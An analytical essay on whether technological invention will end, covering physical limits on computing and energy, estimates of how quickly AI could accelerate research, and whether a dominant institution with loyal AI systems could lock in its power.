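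Summaries of the conjecture often omit the words "important" and "basic". The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, states that people will eventually obtain all technological capabilities that physics allows. With the two words included, the claim is much easier to believe but vaguer, because the conjecture comes with no test for which capabilities are important.

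Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box that represents the space of possible capabilities. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. People eventually develop neglected capabilities because someone finds an indirect route to them, or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route very easy.

The picture of a box being filled assumes that there are finitely many important capabilities to obtain. If there are infinitely many, people could eventually obtain each one without ever having obtained them all, just as someone who counts upwards forever will reach every whole number but never finish counting. The conjecture would then be true, yet invention would go on forever. The argument for a settled future requires a finite number of important capabilities as well as continued research.

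### Two ways the conjecture could be false

Bostrom points out that his conjecture is not true by definition. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people to reach, however long they worked. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues.

These failures would affect political stability in opposite ways. A regime would have fewer surprises to fear if some weapons were too difficult for anyone ever to build. But a weapon that could be built and that nobody has tried to build remains a threat, because a small group could be the first to try even after a thousand years of peace.

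Bostrom doubts that difficulty would hold humanity back for good. If a task divides into feasible steps, humanity can complete it given enough time. The exception would be an enormously complex system that cannot tolerate errors and that engineers could not build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. He mentions the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that safety mechanisms make systems more complex and so create new ways for them to fail. For example, hiring more guards raises the chance that one of them will help thieves.

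Bostrom replies that technology would level off not far above today's level only if such barriers blocked every route to a radically different human condition, through biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike, which seems unlikely. This is a good argument against such a plateau, but it gives less reason to think that any single capability is achievable. An automated police force that never makes a serious mistake, for example, is the kind of complex, error-intolerant system he describes. If such a force were impossible to build, invention could end with rulers still lacking the tool they most wanted.

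### Knowing what is possible before anyone builds it

To learn which technologies are possible before anyone can build them, Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", which means simulating machines on computers or deriving their properties from established physical laws. For example, in 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated how a rocket could reach the speed needed to stay in orbit, 54 years before anyone launched a satellite.

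The method doesn't always settle whether a technology is feasible. Bostrom's example is molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by putting molecules in place. Drexler published a long technical analysis of it in 1992, but researchers still disagreed about whether it could be done when Bostrom wrote.

Theoretical applied science is also better suited to adding to the list of possible technologies than to showing that the list is complete. Tsiolkovsky's calculations showed that satellites were possible, but not that there was nothing else to find. Bostrom says that a mature civilization might have capabilities that people today cannot fully imagine. Showing that a technology is impossible requires a limit that holds for every design, including those nobody has thought of, and physics provides a few such limits.

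### The firm limits

Under known physics, no invention could carry a message faster than light, which travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a colony near the closest star to the Sun rebelled, an order sent in reply from Earth would arrive at least eight years after the revolt began.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot reasoned in 1824 that no engine running on heat can turn all of it into work. The largest possible share is 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub>, where T<sub>h</sub> is the temperature of the heat source and T<sub>c</sub> that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For gas at 1,600°C and surroundings at 27°C, the limit is 84 per cent.

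In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer releases at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases one bit, the smallest unit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Seth Lloyd's 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why. The laws of motion never destroy information, so a bit erased from a computer's memory must go somewhere else. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

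Landauer's limit doesn't apply to operations that can be reversed, such as turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. They erase nothing, so in principle they need not release any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation with reversible operations alone. Real computers make errors, though, and Lloyd notes that removing them takes energy.

Lloyd asked how much computing a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could ever do. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can move from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is a constant of nature. If all the computer's mass were converted to usable energy, E would be mc<sup>2</sup>, about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, and the machine could perform about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Its memory could hold about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. Dividing the work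 among more processors would not raise the total speed, because each would get a smaller share of the energy.

Such a machine would be very hard to operate. Its memory would be a plasma at several hundred million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. He stresses that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits. He estimates that a kilogram of matter in its ordinary form, with one bit stored on each atom, could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second.

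These limits depend on current physics being right. Lloyd says that an exact figure for the memory would need a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not have. A deeper theory could loosen some limits or add new ones, as relativity did when it introduced a maximum speed.

### How close current machines are

Computer chips run far above Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum heat released by erasing a bit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the heat from each switch of a modern logic gate at between a thousand and a million times that minimum, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) puts it at typically 100,000 times. Only slow, idealized operations can reach the limit, so no fast chip will come very close to it.

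*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient the present kind of chip could become. It adds up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, using thousands of combinations of plausible values for each part. Reliable switching alone needs perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum. The central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple four-bit arithmetic operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. The estimate is rough, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

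Newer chips have used up some of this room, though it is hard to say how much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a peak of about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> four-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's B200 chip, from 2024, and about 2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> for the R200, from 2026. The newer chip scores lower because it draws much more power. Its advantage comes from moving data faster, which these figures don't measure. The figures are also the manufacturer's claims, and they count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Ho and colleagues' ceiling is still more than a hundred times higher.

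The limit that Ho and colleagues estimate applies to only one family of designs. They leave out reversible computing, optical connections, analogue chips and chips that compute in memory. An inventor who made one of these work at scale could exceed that limit without breaking any law of physics.

A solar cell made of silicon alone can in theory convert at most 29.4 per cent of the sunlight's energy into electricity, according to Live in the Future, a technology site. Some of the light has too little energy to free an electron in silicon, and much of the rest has more than enough, with the surplus becoming heat. The first practical silicon cell, which Bell Labs made in 1954, was 6 per cent efficient. By early 2026 the record was 27.9 per cent, which ACAP's *What do Professor Martin Green's latest Solar Cell Efficiency Tables #67 tell* described as close to silicon's practical limits. The next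 edition of the tables listed 28.1 per cent, according to pv magazine (2026).

Tandem cells add a layer of another material, perovskite, on top of the silicon, and each layer absorbs the part of the light it converts best. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* describes a 2026 record well above the 29.4 per cent limit, which applies only to cells made of silicon alone. In 2022 the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany reached 47.6 per cent, the highest figure for any kind of solar cell, by stacking four light-absorbing layers under concentrated sunlight. The thermodynamic limit for any solar device is around 93 per cent.

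### How much a late invention can add

Physical limits cap how much a rival can gain by inventing something better. If current machines reach a fraction f of the best performance that physics allows for some process, no invention can multiply their performance by more than 1/f. At 80 per cent of the limit, the largest possible improvement is a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, or 25 per cent.

| Process | Best today | Limit | Largest remaining gain (1/f) |
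|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from a silicon-only cell | 28.13% | 29.4% | 1.05 times |
| Speed of a signal in glass fibre | about 2/3 of light speed | light speed | 1.5 times |
| Electricity from burning gas | about 64% | 100% of the fuel's energy | 1.6 times |
| Electricity from any solar cell | 47.6% | about 93% | 2.0 times |
| Arithmetic per joule, conventional chips | the H100 (2023) | 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations | about 200 times |
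| Arithmetic per second, one kilogram of ordinary matter | about 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | about 10<sup>40</sup> | over 10<sup>20</sup> times |

Long-distance communication shows how improvements can matter less as a technology nears its physical limits. In 1860 news took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. The telegraph cable of 1866 cut this to minutes, a great advantage to any government that had the cable when its enemies did not. A signal in a straight glass fibre from London to New York would take about 28 milliseconds, and light in a vacuum would take 19. Some financial traders would pay for those nine milliseconds, but it is hard to see how anyone could use them to overthrow a state.

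The bound is less useful for a government that is behind the best machines of its day, since f has to be the fraction that the government itself has reached. Small gains can also matter when the outcome of a contest depends on crossing a threshold. If a missile falls 3 per cent short of the enemy's capital, a 5 per cent improvement in range lets it reach the city. Gains also multiply, so a weapon that depends on ten processes, each at 80 per cent of its limit, could in theory become about nine times better, because 1.25<sup>10</sup> is 9.3. To get the full advantage, a rival would have to perfect all ten before anyone copied the first few, which would be hard but not impossible.

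The bound on computing gives almost no protection at present. A factor of 200 is larger than most military advantages in history, and the gap to Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is much larger still. Computing is among the fields furthest from their limits, and it is also the most important one if future politics depends mainly on who can run the most and fastest AI systems.

### Where the bound gives no protection

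The 1/f bound applies to one process at a time, and a rival can switch to another. In 1938 a chemist could have said correctly that no chemical explosive would ever release many times more energy per kilogram than TNT. But fission releases nearly 20 million times as much, and the United States used it against Hiroshima in 1945.

No kilogram of anything can release more energy than mc<sup>2</sup>, roughly a thousand times what fission releases. Limits like this apply even to kinds of weapon that nobody has thought of, so they are the best evidence that the range of possible inventions is bounded. They are usually too far beyond current technology to be much help in predicting the next century.

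Some inventions can't be measured against a physical limit. A flaw in a computer system is just as damaging when the system runs near its maximum speed. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw that let programs read memory they weren't supposed to access. It affected most of the processors Intel had sold since 1995, so someone could have found it at any time in the previous two decades. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has no errors of a given kind, but they usually assume that the hardware works correctly, and Meltdown was a hardware flaw.

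Persuasion has an upper limit, because nobody can convince more than 100 per cent of an audience, but that limit offers little protection. If the best propaganda now wins over one soldier in twenty, it could still become twenty times as effective, and a coup may need far less improvement than that. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives highly persuasive new ideologies as an example of something an intelligence explosion might produce that could upset the balance of power.

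New forms of organization can matter as much as weapons. When revolutionary France began conscripting its young men in 1793, it fought with much the same muskets and cannon as its enemies, but with far larger armies. There may be a finite number of ways to organize an army, a company or a conspiracy, but nobody knows how to calculate how close people are to having found them all. Bostrom counts such methods as technology, so his conjecture covers them, although the physical limits do not.

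### The case for endless invention

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on ideas and growth, compares inventions to recipes. Choosing four different chemical elements in turn from about a hundred gives 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 possibilities, or about 94 million, without counting variations in proportions, temperatures or the order of the steps. Romer argues that people constantly underestimate how many recipes are left because they think of possibilities as adding up rather than multiplying.

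Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on the same thought in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He treats new ideas as combinations of existing ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties to make new ones. With 100 ideas, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If one untried pair in fifty yields a useful new idea, the first round of combinations brings the total to 199 ideas, the second to 494, the third to about 2,500 and the fourth to more than 60,000. Each new idea creates more pairs to try, so the number of untried pairs grows faster with each round.

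In Weitzman's model, growth does not explode along with the number of possible combinations of ideas, because people still have to develop each promising one into a working product. Eventually there are far more candidates than an economy can develop, so growth depends on the effort people put into developing them rather than on the supply of ideas.

Nobody will ever test every possible design, however good their AI. A protein, for example, is a chain made from twenty kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 300 could take about 10<sup>390</sup> different forms. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates how much computation all the matter in the universe can have done since it began. A rough version multiplies his limit on operations per second for one kilogram by the mass of ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms, and by the age of the universe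 in seconds. The result is around 10<sup>121</sup> operations, far fewer than the number of possible proteins.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any transformation of the physical world that the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He is therefore even more confident than Bostrom that difficulty alone will never stop people. But he denies that invention will ever be complete. In his view, every solution raises new problems, any theory may contain errors, and people will always be at the start of an infinite growth of knowledge. He adds that no one can predict what that knowledge will contain, because anyone who could would already have it.

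Deutsch's last point is a strong objection to any confident list of future technologies. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the speed of light limits them, because that limit also applies to what people can do with knowledge they don't yet have, unless relativity turns out to be wrong. Understanding could keep growing forever even if the power of a bomb had a fixed maximum.

### Do endless designs mean endless upheaval?

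Draughts, or checkers, has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Their program can't be beaten, whatever new lines of play opponents invent. Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, but each loses to one of the others. Whether a contest settles therefore depends on whether some design holds up against all the others, not on how many designs are possible.

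Some security problems, like draughts, have been solved for good. In a one-time pad, the sender encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the content, so no future mathematics or faster computer will break the code. Someone could still steal or sell the key.

Other contests look more like rock-paper-scissors. Influenza has circulated for centuries with the same basic abilities, and it keeps reinfecting people because new strains differ from those their immune systems remember. Many kinds of deception may work the same way, since a fraud stops working once everyone has heard of it but can work again after it has been forgotten. If evading police or treaty inspectors is like this, a finite list of methods could produce surprises forever. A rock-paper-scissors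 player can avoid being outguessed by choosing at random, but still loses a third of the rounds on average, so this strategy is no help to a government that can't risk a single loss.

Where performance has a physical limit, new designs can keep improving on old ones forever, but the improvements soon become too small to matter. Suppose each new design's quality is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, where 1 is the limit. The best of the first thousand designs will on average score about 0.999, so all later designs together can add only about a tenth of one per cent.

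If there is no ceiling, or it is extremely distant, later improvements may be as large as early ones. This fairly describes computing at present, and possibly persuasion. Romer and Weitzman were explaining economic growth, to which a better paint contributes as much as an equally profitable weapon. Neither tried to show that a constant share of new ideas will be dangerous to governments, and the growing number of possible pairs of ideas in Weitzman's model doesn't imply it. But the large number of possible designs does make it harder to rule out a dangerous one, because nobody can check them all individually. Confidence that none exists has to come from arguments that cover whole classes of designs, like Shannon's.

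### Slower discovery without an end

MacAskill's fallback claim in the Forethought essay is that change would slow as people explored more of the possible innovations. This could hold even if the number of possible innovations were infinite. Economists find that new ideas take increasing research effort, and progress in single technologies often slows too. LONGi's efficiency record for tandem solar cells rose from 33.9 to 34.6 per cent in the seven months to June 2024, according to PV Tech, and took roughly another two years to reach 35.5.

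"Explored" is ambiguous here. In Weitzman's model, the space of possible inventions grows as people explore it, so the untried share may never shrink. The claim is more plausible for important capabilities, assuming people find the large and easy ones first. People can discover fission, for example, only once.

A slowdown also doesn't guarantee that disruption will ever end. Suppose that a fixed number of designs is tested every year, that their quality varies at random, and that each record-breaking design is disruptive. The chance of a record in a given year is then about one divided by the number of years since testing began. About seven records would come in the first thousand years, and fewer than one in the next thousand. But about seven more would come between the thousandth year and the millionth, and another seven between the millionth and the billionth.

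This world would look settled to anyone alive at the time. But lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues use the term, has to last for millions of years, and a political order would have to survive every one of those records to last that long. If the rate of destabilizing inventions instead declined faster, with ten in the first century and half as many in each century that followed, the world would see about twenty in all, and after a thousand years the expected number still to come would be about 0.02.

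Nobody knows which of these patterns is closer to the truth. In the random-draw version, the number of records depends on how many designs people have tested, however long that took. If testing were a thousand times faster, the first million years' worth of records would arrive within a thousand years.

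## How quickly could AI bring that end closer?

If important inventions do run out, how soon that happens depends on the speed of research. The most detailed case that AI could make it happen much sooner is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse. They argue that advanced AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

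### A century of progress in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse measure by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, grows much faster, though from a small base. In the years up to 2025, developers increased the computation used to train their leading models about 4.5-fold each year, while better algorithms cut the computation required for a given performance to about a third each year. Together, these gains exceed tenfold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that they also cut the computation needed to run a model of fixed ability to about a tenth each year. The supply of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year.

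Suppose AI systems do the work of 100,000 human researchers in a world with ten million. They contribute about 1 per cent of the total, and progress looks much the same as before. If the amount of work they do grows 25-fold each year, they do the work of 2.5 million researchers a year later and 62.5 million the year after that, about six times as much as all the human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort, at 2,400 per cent a year compared with 4 per cent. This exaggerates the gap. AI research effort doubles about 80 times as often, and doublings matter more for what the extra effort can achieve.

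They don't assume that these trends will last. Training runs can grow perhaps another 10,000 times before they hit limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade. In their conservative case, AI matches human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing. Research effort then grows about fivefold a year, or ten million times in the following decade. In their aggressive case, it grows 25 times a year and ends the decade a hundred trillion times larger. (One passage gives the conservative figure as ten billion, but its components multiply to ten million.)

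If AI systems can improve the algorithms behind AI, they can produce better AI systems, which can improve the algorithms again without new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that this software feedback loop will accelerate progress. By one measure, current models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood, so the algorithms seem to have plenty of room for improvement.

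The enlarged research force would then work on everything else, from medicines to weapons. This step produces a century of progress in a decade, even in the conservative case, which leaves out the software feedback loop. Industrial growth comes last. Robots able to do skilled manual work would build factories, power plants and more robots, and so supply the chips, laboratories and energy that research needs. This growth could also upset the balance of power without any new invention, since a country with a thousand times the output could build a thousand times as many warheads.

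### Why ideas get harder to find

A larger research force doesn't produce proportionally faster progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising while research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, was falling sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. By the time of the study, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

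A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* column on an early version of the paper objects to the word "harder". Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as one doubling, the same as going from one billion to two billion. Measured by the number of transistors added, researchers have become enormously more productive, so the finding depends on treating steady exponential growth as normal. This doesn't affect the forecast, since MacAskill and Moorhouse also measure progress proportionally, but it matters for the argument about upheaval because destabilizing inventions may not arrive in step with doublings of productivity.

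MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

g = αS<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, and A is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort, and the constant α sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At 0.75, the value they adopt, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about 32 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 2.4, the same researchers would make progress less than a fifth as fast once the level of technology had doubled.

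With these values, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. A century at that rate makes an economy about 3.5 times as productive, which is what "a century of progress" means in the argument. The table shows what the equation implies if research effort grows smoothly for ten years.

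| Growth in research effort over the decade | Progress, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (humans only) | 10 |
| 1,000 times | about 80 |
| 10,000 times | about 125 |
| 10 million times (conservative case) | about 280 |
| 100 trillion times (aggressive case) | about 660 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure for the conservative case is slightly higher, at more than 300 years. They also say that about 600 times as much effort would be enough for a century of progress in a decade, but that assumes effort jumps more than twentyfold at the start. If effort grows smoothly instead, it takes about 2,700 times as much. The conservative case easily exceeds both thresholds.

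The same equation gives less reason to expect invention to end soon. Each further tenfold increase in effort adds only about 58 years of progress. If the last important invention is 1,000 years away at the old rate, reaching it within a decade would take about 10<sup>20</sup> times the present effort. The equation also lets A rise forever, so it can be used to estimate how fast a civilization is moving towards maturity, but not how far away maturity is.

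### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Almost any useful technology speeds up its own improvement a little, but this feedback loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, which must have saved Xerox's own engineers some time after its release in 1959. Photocopiers did not improve explosively as a result, because the gain was too small to produce another of the same size.

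In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI meets this condition. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI improving AI. Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, that they wanted to know whether to expect AI progress to accelerate.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. On past trends, a threefold improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about seven points. Research effort has been tripling each year while algorithms have been improving threefold, so another threefold improvement would take about three times the effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

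The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain.

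Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, equivalent to only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Research as a whole also gains less than engineers do, because it needs computing power as well as people.

The threshold could be wrong too. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent would pass. Research effort has probably grown faster than that recently, which would push the threshold back up. It is reasonable to conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the estimates behind that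 conclusion could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

AI developers report a large change in how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and then began using agents that could write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic says its model Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the first release of its coding agent. Code output per person has risen eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the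 time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the final jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

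Companies must think these tools are useful to spend this much on them. But code and spending are inputs to research, and none of these figures measures how much faster research is going.

METR has tested AI on a research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. Each one per cent of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

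The test was hard because the models started late in the contest, after people had already found the easy improvements. It is still the more relevant kind of test for the end of invention. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI in research to a robot that helps people pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. An AI like that would quickly make the easy inventions and leave the rest for much later.

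Faster AI research might also fail to spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect the earliest acceleration in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If checkable tasks continue to speed up first, AI would help find flaws in software and encryption well before it helped develop new weapons that require laboratory work.

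Forecasters disagree about the timing. In forecasts METR published in August 2025, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computation, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, while people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of machines being able to outperform people at every task, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty years.

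### Experiments, buildings and energy

The growth equation models research as thinking, but much research time is spent waiting for experiments to finish. To learn whether a drug adds ten years to human life, researchers have to give it to people and see how long they live. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow experiments and shortages of equipment and physical labour would hold progress back. In a footnote, they consider a version of the equation, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work because experiments have to be done in sequence. Growth then depends on the logarithm of research effort, and a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent by the end of the decade.

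Effort would still be rising for most of that time, so growth would average only about 10.6 per cent over the decade. That would give about 70 years of progress rather than 280, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this assumption.

They still think such a century is more likely than not, partly because overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enough to make up a century's worth overall. If experiments were scarce, AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and analysing the best ones. People would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

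The point about averages is a good answer to doubts about a century of progress in a decade, but it doesn't support the argument that invention will soon end, because technological maturity requires the slow fields to finish too. If one kind of weapon can only come from ten consecutive experiments of twenty years each, it will take 200 years to arrive, even if every other field is finished within ten years. Better simulations might replace some of the experiments, but it is hard to predict which ones.

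AI research has similar bottlenecks because its experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Better algorithms may also need more computing power. One study they discuss found that training algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Their extreme case is the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do not increase capability unless T also grows.

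Building data centres takes land, electricity and permission. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects, according to an Economist report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

The industrial explosion MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would remove many of these limits. It would begin slowly, since humans would have to help build the first capable robots. Judging by how quickly people already build robots and factories, output could later double every few years or even every few months. Some living things copy themselves faster than that, which suggests doubling times of days or weeks are physically possible.

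Energy use shows how much the doubling time matters. The world uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, it would double about every 23 years and get there in about 1,000 years. If it doubled every year, it would take 44 years.

Nobody knows whether industry could keep up such a pace. About 12 doublings would raise energy use to half the solar energy that reaches Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing that much power would warm the planet by tens of degrees. At one doubling a year, most industry would therefore have to move into space within about a decade. In the last of those years, industry would have to add as much capacity as in all previous years combined.

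Energy also limits research, because AI researchers need electricity. If research effort grew in proportion to energy use for those 44 years, the growth equation would give roughly 670 years of progress at the old rate. More efficient chips and algorithms would add to this, but physical limits cap the gains from chips. A civilization that started thousands of years of progress from maturity might still not have reached it, even with most of a star's energy.

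### What faster research does to upheaval

Suppose that twenty destabilizing inventions remain undiscovered, each with a 1 per cent chance of discovery in any year. At first, one would be discovered about every five years. After *t* years, the expected number left is 20 × 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, which falls to one after about 300 years. If research were ten times faster, each invention would have a 10 per cent chance of discovery a year.

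| | Old speed | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets at the start | one every five years | two a year |
| Expected upsets in the first decade | about 2 | about 13 |
| Time until one is expected to remain | about 300 years | just under 30 years |
| Total number of upsets | 20 | 20 |

Faster research shortens the period of new inventions without reducing their number, so they come closer together. Under the growth equation, making research ten times faster would take about 22 times the effort at first, and more later as ideas got harder to find.

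Crowding is harmful because people and institutions don't speed up along with research. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 happening in a decade. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. In the faster version of the example, a government would have about six months to negotiate a treaty before the next upset, and many treaties take longer than that to draft.

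However, twenty destabilizing inventions might not cause twenty upheavals. Printing had existed for almost seventy years when the Reformation began. If one invention replaced another within a few months, the earlier one might never spread widely enough to unseat anybody. People might also live through several of these inventions as a single long crisis, which could be either easier or much harder to survive than twenty separate ones.

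The example also assumes that all the inventions are equally hard to find. Suppose there are three more, each with only a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered in any year. At the original pace of research, it would take about 11,000 years for the expected number of these three still undiscovered to fall below one. Research ten times faster would cut this to about 1,100 years, and research a thousand times faster to 11. But if finding them depended on slow experiments that AI couldn't speed up, it would still take about 11,000 years.

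With research ten times faster, almost all of the twenty easier inventions would arrive within about thirty years, but the three hard ones would nearly always still be missing. One of those three would then cause an upset about once every 330 years on average. There would still be about a one in four chance of such an upset in the next century, even though people could easily mistake the lull for the end of invention.

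## During rapid invention, does the leader lose its place or secure it?

If one government, company or alliance became so strong that no remaining discovery could dislodge it, observers would know roughly how the long run would turn out, possibly well before invention ended. Rapid invention could instead keep removing leaders, so that nobody stays in power for long until the important inventions run out.

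### Could new technology overthrow a dominant institution?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that new technology would not overthrow an institution that had uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted. They mainly imagine one that most of the world's economic and military powers set up together and give the means to defend itself.

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how such an institution could preserve its aims. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and every police and military robot would obey that constitution and stop anyone from building robots that didn't. The institution would store copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

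An institution that ran most of the world's research would usually be the first to have a new weapon, and could prepare a defence before anyone else built the weapon. Even if a rival built it first, the institution would have far more machines. Suppose that strength is the number of machines multiplied by the performance of each. If the institution owns 99 per cent of the world's computing power, everyone else together needs machines 99 times as good to match it. But if the institution's machines perform at a fraction f of the physical limit, no rival machine can be more than 1/f times as good.

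| Institution's share of computing power | How much better rivals' machines must be | Institution is safe from better machines above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 times | 67% of the limit |
| 90% | 9 times | 11% of the limit |
| 99% | 99 times | about 1% of the limit |

A very dominant institution could therefore stop worrying about better machines while most of the possible improvement was still to come. It would first have to improve on today's machines, because current AI chips are less than a hundredth as efficient as the estimated limit for conventional designs.

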